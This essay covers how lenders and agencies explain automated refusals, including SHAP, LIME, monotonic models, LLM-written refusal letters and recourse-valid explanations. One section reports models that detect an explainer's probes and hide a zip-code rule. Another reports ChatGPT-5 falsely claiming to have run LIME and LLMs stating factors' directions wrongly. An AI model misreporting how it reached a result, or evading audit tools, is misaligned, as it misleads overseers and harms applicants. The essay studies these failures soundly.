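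With several reference applicants, the order of the reasons can depend on whether the lender measures differences in score or in default risk. Suppose our applicant scores 450, which means a 50% chance of default, and the lender compares her with three people it approved. The first has the same number of inquiries as she does but much lower utilization, and scores 750. The other two have the same utilization as she does but fewer inquiries, and each scores 550. Utilization accounts for a gap of 300 points in one comparison and none in the other two, an average of 100. Inquiries account for 100 points in two of the three comparisons, an average of 67, so utilization is the top reason. The chance of default is 1.5% for the person who scores 750 and 20% for each of the other two. Measured in default risk, utilization accounts for an average of about 16 percentage points and inquiries for 20,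 so inquiries become the top reason.

This happens because averaging before a conversion gives a different result from averaging after it. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example with log odds of default of 0 and 4, which average 2. Averaging the matching probabilities, 50% and 98%, and converting the result back to log odds gives 1.05.

When features interact, measuring their effects in log odds instead of percentage points can reverse their ranking, even with a single reference applicant, provided there are at least three features. Suppose the reference applicant has a 2% chance of default. Giving her the refused applicant's utilization leaves it at 2%, while giving her the refused applicant's inquiries raises it to 10%. But if she already has the refused applicant's missed payments, the utilization raises it to 50% and the inquiries only to 30%. With three features, the difference between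 the Shapley values of utilization and inquiries is the average of the differences in these two cases. In percentage points, utilization's effect is 8 smaller in the first case and 20 larger in the second, so utilization ranks higher. In log odds, its effect is 1.7 smaller and then 0.85 larger, so inquiries rank higher.

A blog post, *The Explainability Trap*, reports that this has happened in lending. In its example, SHAP gave the number of bankruptcies as the top reason, but the top reason for the final score was the number of inquiries. The example does not appear in the study of SHAP and credit risk that the post links to, so it is best treated as an illustration of what could happen.

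The post assumes that the true ranking of reasons is the one computed on the final score. Merrill and colleagues similarly argue that a lender that wants to approve a fixed share of applications should explain an applicant's rank, because that is what it cares about. This is reasonable, but the lender would refuse exactly the same people if it used the matching cutoff in log odds, so its decisions can't be used to determine which ranking of reasons is faithful. The lender has to pick a scale, just as it has to pick a reference group, and should at least use the same scale for everybody.

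### When methods disagree

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) dates from 2016. It generates many artificial records close to the applicant's, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. One common version of SHAP also fits a formula to artificial records, but it weights the records so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

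The difference matters when a penalty stays the same above a threshold. Suppose a model subtracts 40 points from anyone who uses more than 80% of their available credit, and an applicant uses 95%. If LIME is fitted only to records close to hers, nearly all of them carry the same penalty, so it gives utilization almost no weight. A Shapley calculation that compares her with someone who uses 30% assigns all 40 points to utilization. The LIME result correctly indicates that a small repayment won't help her, but it is a poor explanation of why she was refused.

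*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) measured how much explanation methods disagree on credit data. It compared three sets of explanations, one labelled FICO, one from SHAP and one from a causal score called RESP. For each applicant, it took the top four reasons from each of two methods and divided the number of shared reasons by the number of distinct reasons across both lists. Sharing one reason out of four gives 0.14, and sharing two gives 0.33. The average was 0.21 for FICO and SHAP, 0.26 for RESP and SHAP, and 0.28 for FICO and RESP. So an applicant could expect two methods to agree on one or two of her top four reasons.

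Some of the disagreement concerned the time since the last inquiry, which was the most frequent top reason under the other two methods but never came first under SHAP. The paper attributes this to the way its version of SHAP filled in missing values from the records in the dataset, and says a more sophisticated way of filling them in would probably have avoided it. If so, the flaw was specific to that setup and doesn't count against Shapley values in general, but a lender that bought the software might never have noticed it. Warnings that methods can disagree outright are now standard, and *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, another chapter of the same online textbook, cites Krishna and colleagues (2024) for this.

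Researchers at Stanford and FinRegLab, a research organization, tested commercial explanation tools on lending models around 2022. Zest AI, whose own tool was among those tested, reports the results. Some tools could reliably identify features related to an individual refusal, and the most accurate all used a version of SHAP. LIME did badly. The best Shapley-based approach worked as well on machine learning models as on simple ones.

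Zest AI also concedes that the models were not ones lenders used and that the study did not group variables into reason codes. The company says it has since extended the test to groups, by replacing the applicant's values for the variables behind a stated reason with those of approved borrowers. If the reason was real, the applicant's predicted risk should fall. This is a sensible test that any lender could run. But both inquiries and utilization would pass it in the scorecard example, so it can catch a false reason without showing which of two true reasons is the principal one.

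### Equally accurate models

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) tested how far retraining alone can shift a model's explanations. They trained 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, using identical settings and changing only the random numbers used in training. The models were almost equally good at separating customers who went on to default from those who didn't, scoring between 0.774 and 0.781 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

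Lin and Wang then ranked 79 features in each model by their total SHAP values across all customers. The ranks of the most and least important features changed little from model to model. The credit limit, for example, came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Ranks in the middle were less stable. One feature, which recorded whether a customer had carried a card balance in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

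Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.98. It covers all 79 features, and a good deal of the agreement comes from those at the top and bottom, whose ranks were steady. The rankings also reflect each feature's importance for the average customer. A refused applicant's main reasons may well include a feature of middling general importance, because her own value for it is unusual. Lin and Wang did not check whether individual customers kept their top reasons from one model to the next. They advise lenders to be careful with a feature that ranks high but whose rank varies between models.

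Grouping related features would probably remove some of the instability. Lin and Wang split each month's payment status into separate yes-or-no features, and a letter would combine most of these under a phrase such as "late payments".

### Models built to mislead the explainer

This section has so far assumed that the lender is honest. But a model can be designed to detect when an attribution method is testing it and change its outputs so that the method gives misleading reasons (Slack and colleagues, 2020, cited in the textbook chapter on explanation quality).

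A lender can hide its real reasons from LIME and many versions of SHAP because these programs test the model with artificial records. A lender that wants to refuse people from certain neighborhoods could build one model that relies on zip code and another that uses only income and debts. It could then add a filter that sends plausible records to the first model and implausible ones, such as a 22-year-old with a thirty-year credit history, to the second. Real applicants would be refused because of their zip code, while the explanation program would mostly receive the second model's outputs and report income and debts as the reasons.

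Using real people as references makes such a scheme harder but doesn't rule it out. Sudjianto and Burakov draw their references from the applicant pool, but their calculation mixes one person's payment record with another's card debts, and they don't check whether the combinations are plausible. An auditor who suspects such a scheme would do better to compare decisions on real applicants who are alike in almost everything but zip code, or to read the source code.

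### Simpler models or explanations after the fact

Many of these difficulties come from explaining a complicated model after it has made its decision. One response is to restrict the model, commonly by requiring *monotonicity*, which means that a feature may affect the score in only one direction. For example, more missed payments can never raise the score.

The simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov shows what can happen otherwise. They deliberately made short credit histories less risky for people who used a lot of their available credit. The refused applicant with the overdue account had a credit history of more than 24 years. Compared with the random group, its length counted against her and was the second-largest contribution. A letter that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would have been faithful to the model, but she would surely have taken it for a mistake.

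McBurnett and colleagues, writing on behalf of Equifax, argue for restrictions. Equifax's NeuroDecision product is a neural network with monotonicity built in. They claim that the unrestricted networks they compared with it produced nonsensical reasons for consumers and began to predict less well within a few months of use. They also argue against using a simpler model to explain a network. When they built a logistic regression, a model much like a scorecard, from the same 30 variables, its reason codes differed from the network's for 95% of consumers.

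That number includes people who got the same reasons in a different order, and the stand-in was poor. It gave scores from 348 to 563 to consumers whom the network scored at 400. A stand-in fitted closely to the network's own scores might have done better. The paper also requires that an explanation use only the consumer's own data, which would exclude both of the CFPB commentary's methods. "Points below maximum", the method the paper describes as standard, meets this requirement.

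Zest AI defends explanations computed afterwards. It says that lenders already use computers to work out reason codes for simple models, and that nobody can understand a decision just by reading an equation with several dozen variables. It also says that Shapley calculations aren't comparable to stand-in models, because they are run on the actual model. Its main argument is that simple models are less accurate, so lenders who use them refuse people who would have repaid. It says that lenders who switched to its models often approved 40% more Black and Hispanic borrowers without taking on more risk.

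The first two points are fair. Zest AI goes too far when it calls Shapley's mathematics the only defensible way to explain these models. The mathematics doesn't determine the reference group, the scale or the grouping, and each of these can change the top reason. The 40% figure comes from Zest AI itself.

Independent evidence is mixed on how much accuracy a model loses when it is required to be monotonic. *Credit Scores* (2024) compared a widely used conventional score with a machine learning model and found that the score put many borrowers in the wrong risk class, especially those with low scores. The paper mentions monotonicity as one restriction that scoring companies may face, but the companies don't publish their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two models it explains. In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, a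 study from the software company Intuit, Wang, Lesner and colleagues found that a tree-based model with monotonicity built in beat a scorecard by 7% on a standard measure of how well a model separates good loans from bad. A monotonic model can therefore still keep some of the benefits of machine learning.

The two camps are also partly arguing about different problems. Monotonicity prevents reasons that point the wrong way, but a monotonic model can still contain interactions, and the lender has to divide their effects among the factors. A purely additive model removes that problem as well, but probably loses more accuracy. Whatever restrictions are placed on the model, the lender still has to choose a reference group, as with the three-factor scorecard.

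## Language models that score borrowers or write up the score

A lender could get reasons for a credit decision from an LLM in two ways. It could give the LLM the whole application and ask for both a risk estimate and the reasons for it. Or it could keep its ordinary scoring model and use the LLM only to explain the score in plain English.

### LLMs that estimate the risk themselves

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, had LLMs both score borrowers and explain the scores. They used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lending platform, with 21 features for each loan. Three LLMs (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) received the features as a list of names and values, with no examples of past loans, and returned a chance of repayment with a brief explanation. For comparison, the researchers trained LightGBM,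 which builds a model from many small decision trees, on four-fifths of the loans.

LightGBM, the ordinary model, was the most accurate. In 73% of pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, it gave the better score to the one who repaid. The figure was 67% for Gemma, 65% for Llama and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining Gemma with LightGBM gave 70%, so adding the language model did not improve on LightGBM alone.

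SHAP works on an LLM as it does on any other model, but it takes many calls. For each of 250 borrowers, AlMarri and colleagues put the 21 features in four random orders. In each order, they changed the features of a stand-in record one at a time to the borrower's values, and they did this for five stand-ins. Each pass produced 22 records, counting the starting one, so each borrower required 4 × 5 × 22 = 440 calls to the LLM. The results are rough because four is a tiny sample of the possible orders.

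The researchers also asked each LLM, one feature at a time, whether that feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They compared the answers with the attributions for two features. The answers matched for the loan's sub-grade, which is a credit rating. All three LLMs also answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against a borrower, which matched the attributions for Llama and Qwen. But in Gemma's estimates, high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. If Gemma refused a heavily indebted borrower and cited her debts, the reason would sound sensible even though her high ratio had raised her predicted chance of repayment.

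Two features are too few to show how common such mismatches are. Two months later, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) counted them over 47 features in three tasks. The LLMs predicted whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and whether finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licenses lapse. For each feature, the researchers checked whether higher values went with higher or lower SHAP values across 250 cases, and called the effect neutral if the correlation was within 0.1 of zero. They then asked the LLM for the direction of the feature's effect, with or without a brief reason.

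| LLM | Loan features matched, no reason requested | Loan features matched, reason requested | Average over three tasks, no reason | Average over three tasks, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 25.0% | 29.4% |

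Choosing among the three answers at random would produce a match a third of the time. Gemma did clearly better than that, but Qwen did slightly worse. Asking for a reason raised every model's average, but Mistral's matches on bankruptcy fell from 7 to 4 out of 20.

The wording of the question may explain some of the mismatches. AlMarri and colleagues asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", and in the bankruptcy task the positive outcome was going bankrupt. If an LLM answered "positive" for a profit ratio, the answer could mean that profits are good for a company or that they help to predict bankruptcy. In the loan task the positive outcome was repayment, so a feature that is good for the borrower also makes the positive outcome more likely. When they also gave a reason, the four models did match more often in the loan task, on an average of 52% of features compared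 with 36% in the bankruptcy task.

The test is also limited evidence about any particular letter. When the LLM stated the direction of a feature's effect, it saw only the feature's name, not a borrower's file. Its answers therefore show how well it can describe its general habits, and a model that describes them badly might still give a fair account of one refusal. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the strongest commercial LLMs would do.

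### Where a self-explanation comes from

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from all the text before it. In the first of these studies, the reply format put the estimate before the explanation, so the LLM wrote the explanation as a continuation of text that already included the estimate. No step in that process checks which features affected the estimate. Finding out requires changing the features and running the model again, as SHAP does.

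The same network produces both the estimate and the explanation, so whatever influenced the estimate may also influence the explanation. This could be why self-explanations helped to predict the models' behavior in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues. But the network has also learned how people usually write about credit, so it can produce a sensible paragraph about debt even if debt didn't affect the estimate.

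AlMarri and colleagues suspect that their LLMs inferred the direction of a feature's effect from words in its name, such as "profit" or "liabilities". They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels. This would be a good way to test the suspicion but a poor remedy, because an LLM that has seen no past loans has little except the names to base its prediction on.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied how LLMs explain their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether two shop listings are for the same camera. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B made such decisions, scored how much each part of the records had influenced the answer, and proposed a change that would reverse it. The researchers then asked each model exactly how it had produced the scores and the proposed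 change, and read 20 replies from each.

Most of ChatGPT-5's replies described a run of LIME, including the formula for weighting artificial records by their closeness to the original. LIME needs the model's answers to many altered records, but ChatGPT-5 had produced its decision and scores together in a single reply, so it had not run LIME. Several of the replies acknowledged this, describing the scores as "illustrative placeholders" or the product of a rule of thumb. Llama's replies named different methods for different records, including word similarity, differences in value and setting every score to zero.

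Claude's replies were more consistent. Claude described a simple rule, in which fields that differ between the records count toward the decision and fields that agree count against it, and said this resembled LIME but was not a full run of it. This answer is more honest, but it is still generated text. The researchers only read the replies, so nobody knows whether Claude's scores came from that rule.

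Replies like ChatGPT-5's should worry a lender most, because a compliance officer who reads that the reasons come from LIME, and sees the correct formula, may well file them as the output of an approved method even if LIME never ran. Only a record of the run is safe evidence that a program ran.

Teofili and colleagues also tested the explanations by removing the features that each one ranked highest and measuring how well the LLM still performed. The resulting score should be close to zero if the ranking is faithful. For whole fields, self-explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32. Methods that query the model repeatedly scored below 0.1. The changes that the LLMs proposed reversed the decision in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for changes found by search methods.

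The comparison of proposed changes slightly favors the search methods. One of them, CERTA, keeps altering a record until the answer changes, so its perfect result is partly built in. But the error rate of a fifth to a third still matters. If a lender's letters were wrong that often about what to change, many applicants would work for months on changes that didn't help.

Claude's self-explanations were also much less faithful when its decision was wrong, unless the prompt included worked examples. ChatGPT-5 and Llama showed almost no difference. If the pattern carried over to lending, applicants who were wrongly refused, and so had good grounds for a complaint, would get less faithful explanations than those who were rightly refused.

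### LLMs that explain another model's score

If an ordinary model makes the decision, the lender can compute attributions and give them to the LLM. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They trained two models on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features: a logistic regression, and XGBoost, another program that combines decision trees. For 500 borrowers, they ranked the features by their contribution to the prediction, using coefficients for the logistic regression and SHAP for XGBoost. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the same ranking.

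When the prompt contained the ranking, the LLMs made one error in 3,000 replies, changing "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". But the prompt told them to copy the list exactly, and the replies contained only feature names. The LLMs didn't have to turn the list into sentences or state whether a feature had helped or harmed the borrower. The result shows that these LLMs can copy a list, which a lender's existing software can also do.

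In the other condition, the prompts gave the LLMs the borrower's details and the predicted chance of default, but no ranking, and asked for the four most important features. Some also included two worked examples, the riskiest and the safest borrower in the training data, with the correct answers. The table gives the average number of the LLM's four features that were also on the model's list.

| LLM | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
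|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 0.7 right on average, so without examples the LLMs did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. None of their roughly 3,000 lists contained all four of the right features.

Random guessing should give a result near 0.7, so the results below that need explaining. One possible cause is that Geng and colleagues ranked the logistic regression's features by multiplying each coefficient by the borrower's own value, without comparing her with a reference group. Unless they rescaled the values first, a feature with large values for everybody, such as a credit score of about 700, could rank near the top even if this borrower's value was typical. The LLMs had no information about this ranking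 method until they were given examples, which may be why the examples helped more with the logistic regression than with XGBoost.

The task has no reliable solution, however the features are ranked, because two models can give the same borrower the same chance of default for different reasons, and the prompt contained only her details and the estimate. Without the attributions, an LLM can at best describe what usually makes borrowers risky. A better LLM would describe this more accurately, but it still couldn't determine which model the lender used.

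In the first study by AlMarri and colleagues, LightGBM unexpectedly predicted a higher chance of repayment when the interest rate was higher, perhaps because the sub-grade had already accounted for most of the risk that the rate reflects. In all three LLMs, a higher rate lowered the predicted chance. If one of the LLMs had written LightGBM's refusal letters from general knowledge, it would probably have cited high interest rates as a reason, even though they had counted in the borrower's favor.

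### Naming the right factor with the wrong direction

Supplying the attributions does not remove this danger. In *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026) built three explanation systems on mortgage data from Freddie Mac, a large American buyer of home loans. One explained an XGBoost model with SHAP, another explained a model of the connections between loans, and the third combined both kinds of data. A small and a large LLM with extra training for the task, and Gemini 2.5 without it, turned the results into narratives. The narratives reliably named the factors that influenced the prediction but were less reliable about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk.

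Suppose a woman owes $9,000 on her credit cards. She has four cards with limits of $5,000 each, two of them unused, so she is using 45% of her available credit. The lender's model takes 30 points off her score for this and adds 8 for her record of keeping several accounts open. Both factors are among the largest in her file, and the LLM writes:

"We declined your application because you use a large share of your available credit and have too many open accounts."

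The sentence names two factors that did affect her score. But if she responds by closing the two unused cards, she loses the 8 points and her $9,000 of debt takes up 90% of her remaining limit, so her next application will do worse than this one. If the letter had mentioned only her use of credit, she would have paid down her balance.

Even a vague reason like "number of credit accounts", which the CFPB commentary allows, would have done less harm, because it leaves open whether the factor helped or hurt the applicant. A sentence about a factor in a narrative nearly always implies one or the other. If a refusal letter describes a factor that helped the applicant as one that hurt her, it also gives a false reason for the refusal.

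*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports such a failure in a typical system. The prompt gave a small LLM, Phi-2, the four main factors behind a prediction, each with a sign showing whether it had raised or lowered the predicted risk. In the audited case, the LLM described three factors that had lowered the risk as raising it. The prompt also asked the LLM to name at least three features and describe how they changed the risk. This may have encouraged the error, since an LLM writing about a borrower's risk tends to describe every factor it mentions as adding to that risk.

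The paper links the failure to instability in the attributions, and points out that the more common sign for income appeared in only 53% of cases. But stable attributions could produce roughly the same split. A low income raises the risk and a high one lowers it, so if about half of the borrowers earn less than the reference group, about half of the signs will go each way. This does mean that the name of the feature isn't enough to tell whether income helped or hurt an applicant. That requires looking at her own attribution.

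One bad case from an LLM with 2.7 billion parameters proves little, but the study by Zandi and colleagues makes it more worrying because they tested a 70-billion-parameter LLM and a commercial one. They also found that how well narratives kept to the evidence depended more on the choice of explanation system than on the choice of LLM. A lender that gets poor narratives should therefore look at what it puts into the prompt before it pays for a larger model.

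Borrowers can't be expected to catch these errors. When credit professionals and other people rated the same narratives, the professionals applied stricter standards of evidence. Most borrowers aren't credit professionals, and they don't have the attributions to compare with the letter they receive.

### Are the tests themselves sound?

Much of this evidence comes from changing an LLM's input and seeing how its output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests don't suit the explanations LLMs give for their own outputs, because the tests rest on assumptions, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020, that don't hold for LLMs.

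Comparing one decision with one explanation assumes that the model reasons the same way each time. LLMs can answer an identical prompt differently on different runs, so a mismatch may be due to chance. Researchers can deal with this by repeating the test. Teofili and colleagues ran theirs five times, with the LLMs set to vary their wording as little as possible, and the results varied by less than 5%.

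The tests also assume that an LLM treats similar inputs in similar ways. But even a missing comma can alter an LLM's answer, so a tester who removes a feature can't always tell whether its absence or the new layout changed the answer. AlMarri and colleagues accept that the order and phrasing of the features might have affected their results. This is less of a problem for a lender than for a scientist studying how LLMs behave in general, because the lender sends every application through one template and only needs to know whether the reasons are right for that template.

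The remaining assumption is that removing parts of the input shows how much each contributed. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that an altered input may look so unnatural that the LLM does something it would never do with a real one, such as refusing to answer. In the LendingClub data, for example, a sub-grade of F5 belongs to grade F, but SHAP switches features one at a time, so it can produce a loan with grade A and sub-grade F5, or a $25,000 loan with monthly payments of $66. LightGBM would process such a record like any other, but an LLM might react to the contradiction in a way that reveals little about how it treats real borrowers.

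Another objection is that SHAP is not a definitive account of how a model works, so an explanation can disagree with SHAP without being wrong. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions depend on the stand-in records and on how many combinations the program tries. As the previous section showed, the choice of reference group alone can change an applicant's top reason, and established methods may agree on only one or two of her top four reasons. After seeing two examples, GPT-4-turbo matched SHAP about as closely as that. A critic could fairly ask why an LLM should agree with SHAP more closely than other methods do.

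Together, these objections make the exact percentages weak evidence. The table of 47 features does not show that Gemma is wrong about 43% of what influences it, because some of the mismatches probably come from the question, the contradictory records or the small number of orders.

But several findings don't depend on those tests. If the prompt lists a factor as lowering the risk and the narrative describes it as raising the risk, the narrative is wrong about its input, whether or not the attributions were accurate. ChatGPT-5's accounts of running LIME were false regardless of which features mattered. The argument that an LLM can't work out another model's reasons from the borrower's details doesn't depend on the tests either, because it rests on logic.

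When a language model scores borrowers, the changes a letter proposes can still be partly tested. If a letter tells a borrower that a smaller loan would have been approved, the lender can run the application again with the smaller loan. This needs no SHAP values, and a smaller loan is a natural input. Results could vary between runs, so the lender should repeat the test. If the result is nearly always a refusal, the letter was wrong.

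Neither objection helps a lender that wants to rely on self-explanations. If the tests are too weak to show that an explanation is unfaithful, they can't show that it is faithful either, and the lender still has to give accurate reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't dispute this. They want people to treat self-explanations as arguments to examine, or to use them to put more reliable explanations into plain language.

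### Writing from stored attributions

These studies mostly favor the same design: an ordinary model makes the prediction, a separate program computes the attributions, and the LLM only does the writing. Geng and colleagues recommend using LLMs this way, and *CredWise* (2026) describes such a system for lenders. The system keeps the SHAP attributions separate from both the prediction and any passages it retrieves from the lender's written policy. Retrieved passages can't change the prediction, and the system records which section of the policy each one came from.

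Keeping policy text separate matters because a policy describes what a lender does in general. In the car-loan example, the lender had a rule about job history. An LLM given that rule and the application could easily write a paragraph about the applicant's fourteen months in her job in which every statement was accurate, even though the rule had nothing to do with her refusal.

When the model refuses the borrower with four cards, the design would have the software save each attribution with its sign, such as 30 points lost for her use of credit and 8 gained for her open accounts. The software removes every factor that helped her, matches the rest to approved phrases, and gives the LLM only those phrases. After the LLM writes the letter, another program lists each factor in the text with its stated direction and compares the list with the saved record. If anything differs, the lender discards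 the letter and sends its standard wording instead.

Checking the text after the LLM writes it is the step lenders are most likely to skip. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* restricted the prompt to a few factors and set the LLM to choose the most likely next word every time, but the LLM still got the directions wrong. The paper concludes that such restrictions are necessary but not enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise recommend a verification step in addition to tight prompts and fixed output formats.

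Checking prose is difficult. "Your long credit history could not make up for your card debts" correctly describes a factor that helped the applicant, but a program that searches for the names of helpful factors would reject the sentence. Another LLM could read it properly but would sometimes make its own mistakes. The lender can make checking easier by asking for short sentences with one factor in each, but the letter then looks much like the standard phrases it was supposed to replace. For a list of four reasons, those phrases are probably good enough, and an LLM is more useful for answering an applicant's questions about the reasons or translating them.

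Even a perfect check shows only that the letter agrees with the attributions. If the lender chose a poor reference group or ranked overlapping features separately, the LLM will still put the resulting flawed reasons into good English. The lender does gain traceability, which lets an auditor check separately whether the stored numbers were right.

A lender that lets an LLM make the decision has no attributions to store unless it computes them separately, which takes a few hundred calls per applicant. Teofili and colleagues propose a method called ELLMER that takes less computation. It collects self-explanations from several prompts, picks out the features they mention most, and runs the full tests mainly on those. In their experiments, this was nearly as faithful as running the full tests on everything, with as little as a tenth of the computation. In lending, however, it could miss an influence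 that the self-explanations leave out, such as the applicant's neighborhood, which is the kind a regulator would most want to find. For applications made up of ordinary numbers, the lender can avoid this problem by using a model like LightGBM, which was more accurate in the LendingClub test and takes far less computation to explain.

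## Refusals that rest on several rules at once

When several rules would each have been enough to refuse an application, a letter that names only one can mislead the person who acts on it, even if the letter exactly matches the record of the decision.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from public housing. A family has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Under the rules of HUD, the US housing department, either fact makes the family ineligible. An LLM given the rules and the application said that the family's assets exceeded the limit, which was true, and cited the right regulation. If the family brings its assets under $100,000 and applies again, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

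The family might also have been able to overcome the bar on homeowners. The federal regulation *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* (eCFR) lists several exceptions, including one for families that are offering the home for sale. A family that knew about both rules could have put its home on the market before reapplying.

Cases like this also make it harder to test whether a stated reason is faithful. In the car-loan example, the debt ratio was both necessary and sufficient for the refusal, as Pawar and colleagues use those terms. Here the assets and the home are each sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the other would have led to the same refusal. An auditor who changed one input at a time would get a refusal each time and might wrongly conclude that neither was a real reason.

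### When one reason is enough

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision on the same request. The request must stay the same because a student who wants a Pell grant gains little from learning that she could apply for a different kind of aid.

Under this definition, a reason is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be dropped. The family's refusal has two reasons, each a single fact. The family will still be refused if either reason remains, so a useful explanation has to cite at least one fact from every reason. An explanation that gives only one reason is useful only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others.

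In symbols, let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the reasons, leaving out any facts that belong to the request itself, and let Δ be the set of cited facts that the person may change. Then

$$\text{the explanation is recourse-valid}\iff \Delta\cap R_j\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for every } j$$

The right-hand side means that Δ shares at least one fact with every reason. Any reason it misses would still guarantee a refusal. When Δ misses none, the facts outside it don't contain a complete reason, so they can't guarantee a refusal, and some new values for the facts in Δ must lead to approval. The formula doesn't apply when the request alone guarantees a refusal, because no explanation could then help. Arunkumar does not claim this as new theory, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general version for classifiers.

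In a hypothetical insurance claim, a homeowner claims for water damage under a policy that requires notice within 30 days and excludes slow leaks. The insurer's file says that she gave notice on day 40 and that a slow leak caused the damage. She can't change when she gave notice or what caused the damage, but she can correct the file if it is wrong about either.

| Day of notice | Cause of damage | Decision |
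|---|---|---|
| 40 | Slow leak | Refused |
| 10 | Slow leak | Refused |
| 40 | Burst pipe | Refused |
| 10 | Burst pipe | Paid |

If the refusal letter mentions only late notice, the claimant may find a phone record that proves she called on day 10, and the insurer will still refuse the claim for the other reason. The two reasons depend on different facts, so she needs to know both.

Now suppose the policy instead excludes damage that happens while the house is empty. The file gives March 1 as the date of the damage and April 10 as the date of notice, and the house was empty from February 20 to March 20. Both reasons now depend on the date of the damage. If the letter states that she gave notice on April 10, more than 30 days after the damage on March 1, she can check both dates. If she can prove that the pipe burst on March 25, both reasons fail, because she gave notice 16 days later and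 the house was no longer empty.

### What the language models wrote

Arunkumar tested how often LLMs write explanations that fail in this way. Programs made every decision using seven sets of rules, and the LLMs only explained the decisions. Three sets covered US benefits: food assistance, public housing and student aid. The other four controlled access to documents and code or checked software before it could run.

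Each set of rules was small enough for a computer to check every combination of facts. In six of the seven sets, 95% to 100% of refusals with at least two reasons could not be reversed by addressing just one of them. The exception was a set of rules for access to code, where the reasons all depended on the person's role, so addressing any one of them was enough to reverse the refusal.

For each set of rules, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 cases. Twenty LLMs wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts, though the larger models explained only the cases with several reasons. The standard prompt contained the rules, the request and the decision, with an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another LLM listed the facts cited in each explanation, and a program checked whether any change to those facts would reverse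 the refusal.

Arunkumar then asked whether ordinary correctness checks could pick out the explanations that gave recourse. Arunkumar measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1.

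One check tested whether the explanation gave a reason that the rules had actually triggered. On refusals with a single reason, where a true reason is all the person needs, its AUROC reached 0.93 for the smaller models. On refusals with several reasons, its AUROC was 0.49, which is about chance. The check wasn't faulty, but it tested only for a true reason, and a person refused for several reasons needs more than that.

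Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% left the person with no way to reverse the refusal by changing the facts cited. These explanations were no more likely to offer recourse than those that gave no reason in full. An explanation can cite one fact from each of two reasons without stating either completely, and changing those two facts can undo both reasons.

On the cases with several reasons, Gemma-3-12B gave recourse in 23% of its explanations, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 99%. Four open models gave recourse in 40% to 77% of their explanations without extended reasoning, and in 89% to 99% when they reasoned first. But all groups did worse as the number of reasons increased.

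| Number of reasons | 11 small open models | Same models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning | Five commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule helped all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The small models' explanations grew from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6, and for most of these models a larger share of the facts was irrelevant. Asking the LLM what the person should change made almost no difference in the three small models that Arunkumar tried.

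Having the program compute the reasons and putting all of them in the prompt was more reliable, and raised the same three models to an average of 95%. Given neither the reasons nor the text of the rules, the strongest open model fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. As with credit scores, an LLM can't recover the reasons for another system's decision from the applicant's details alone.

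### Asking a judge the right question

Many developers use a second LLM to grade explanations. Arunkumar gave three LLM judges the case, the rules and an explanation, and asked them to rate the explanation from 1 to 5 on several questions. Asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings predicted recourse only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

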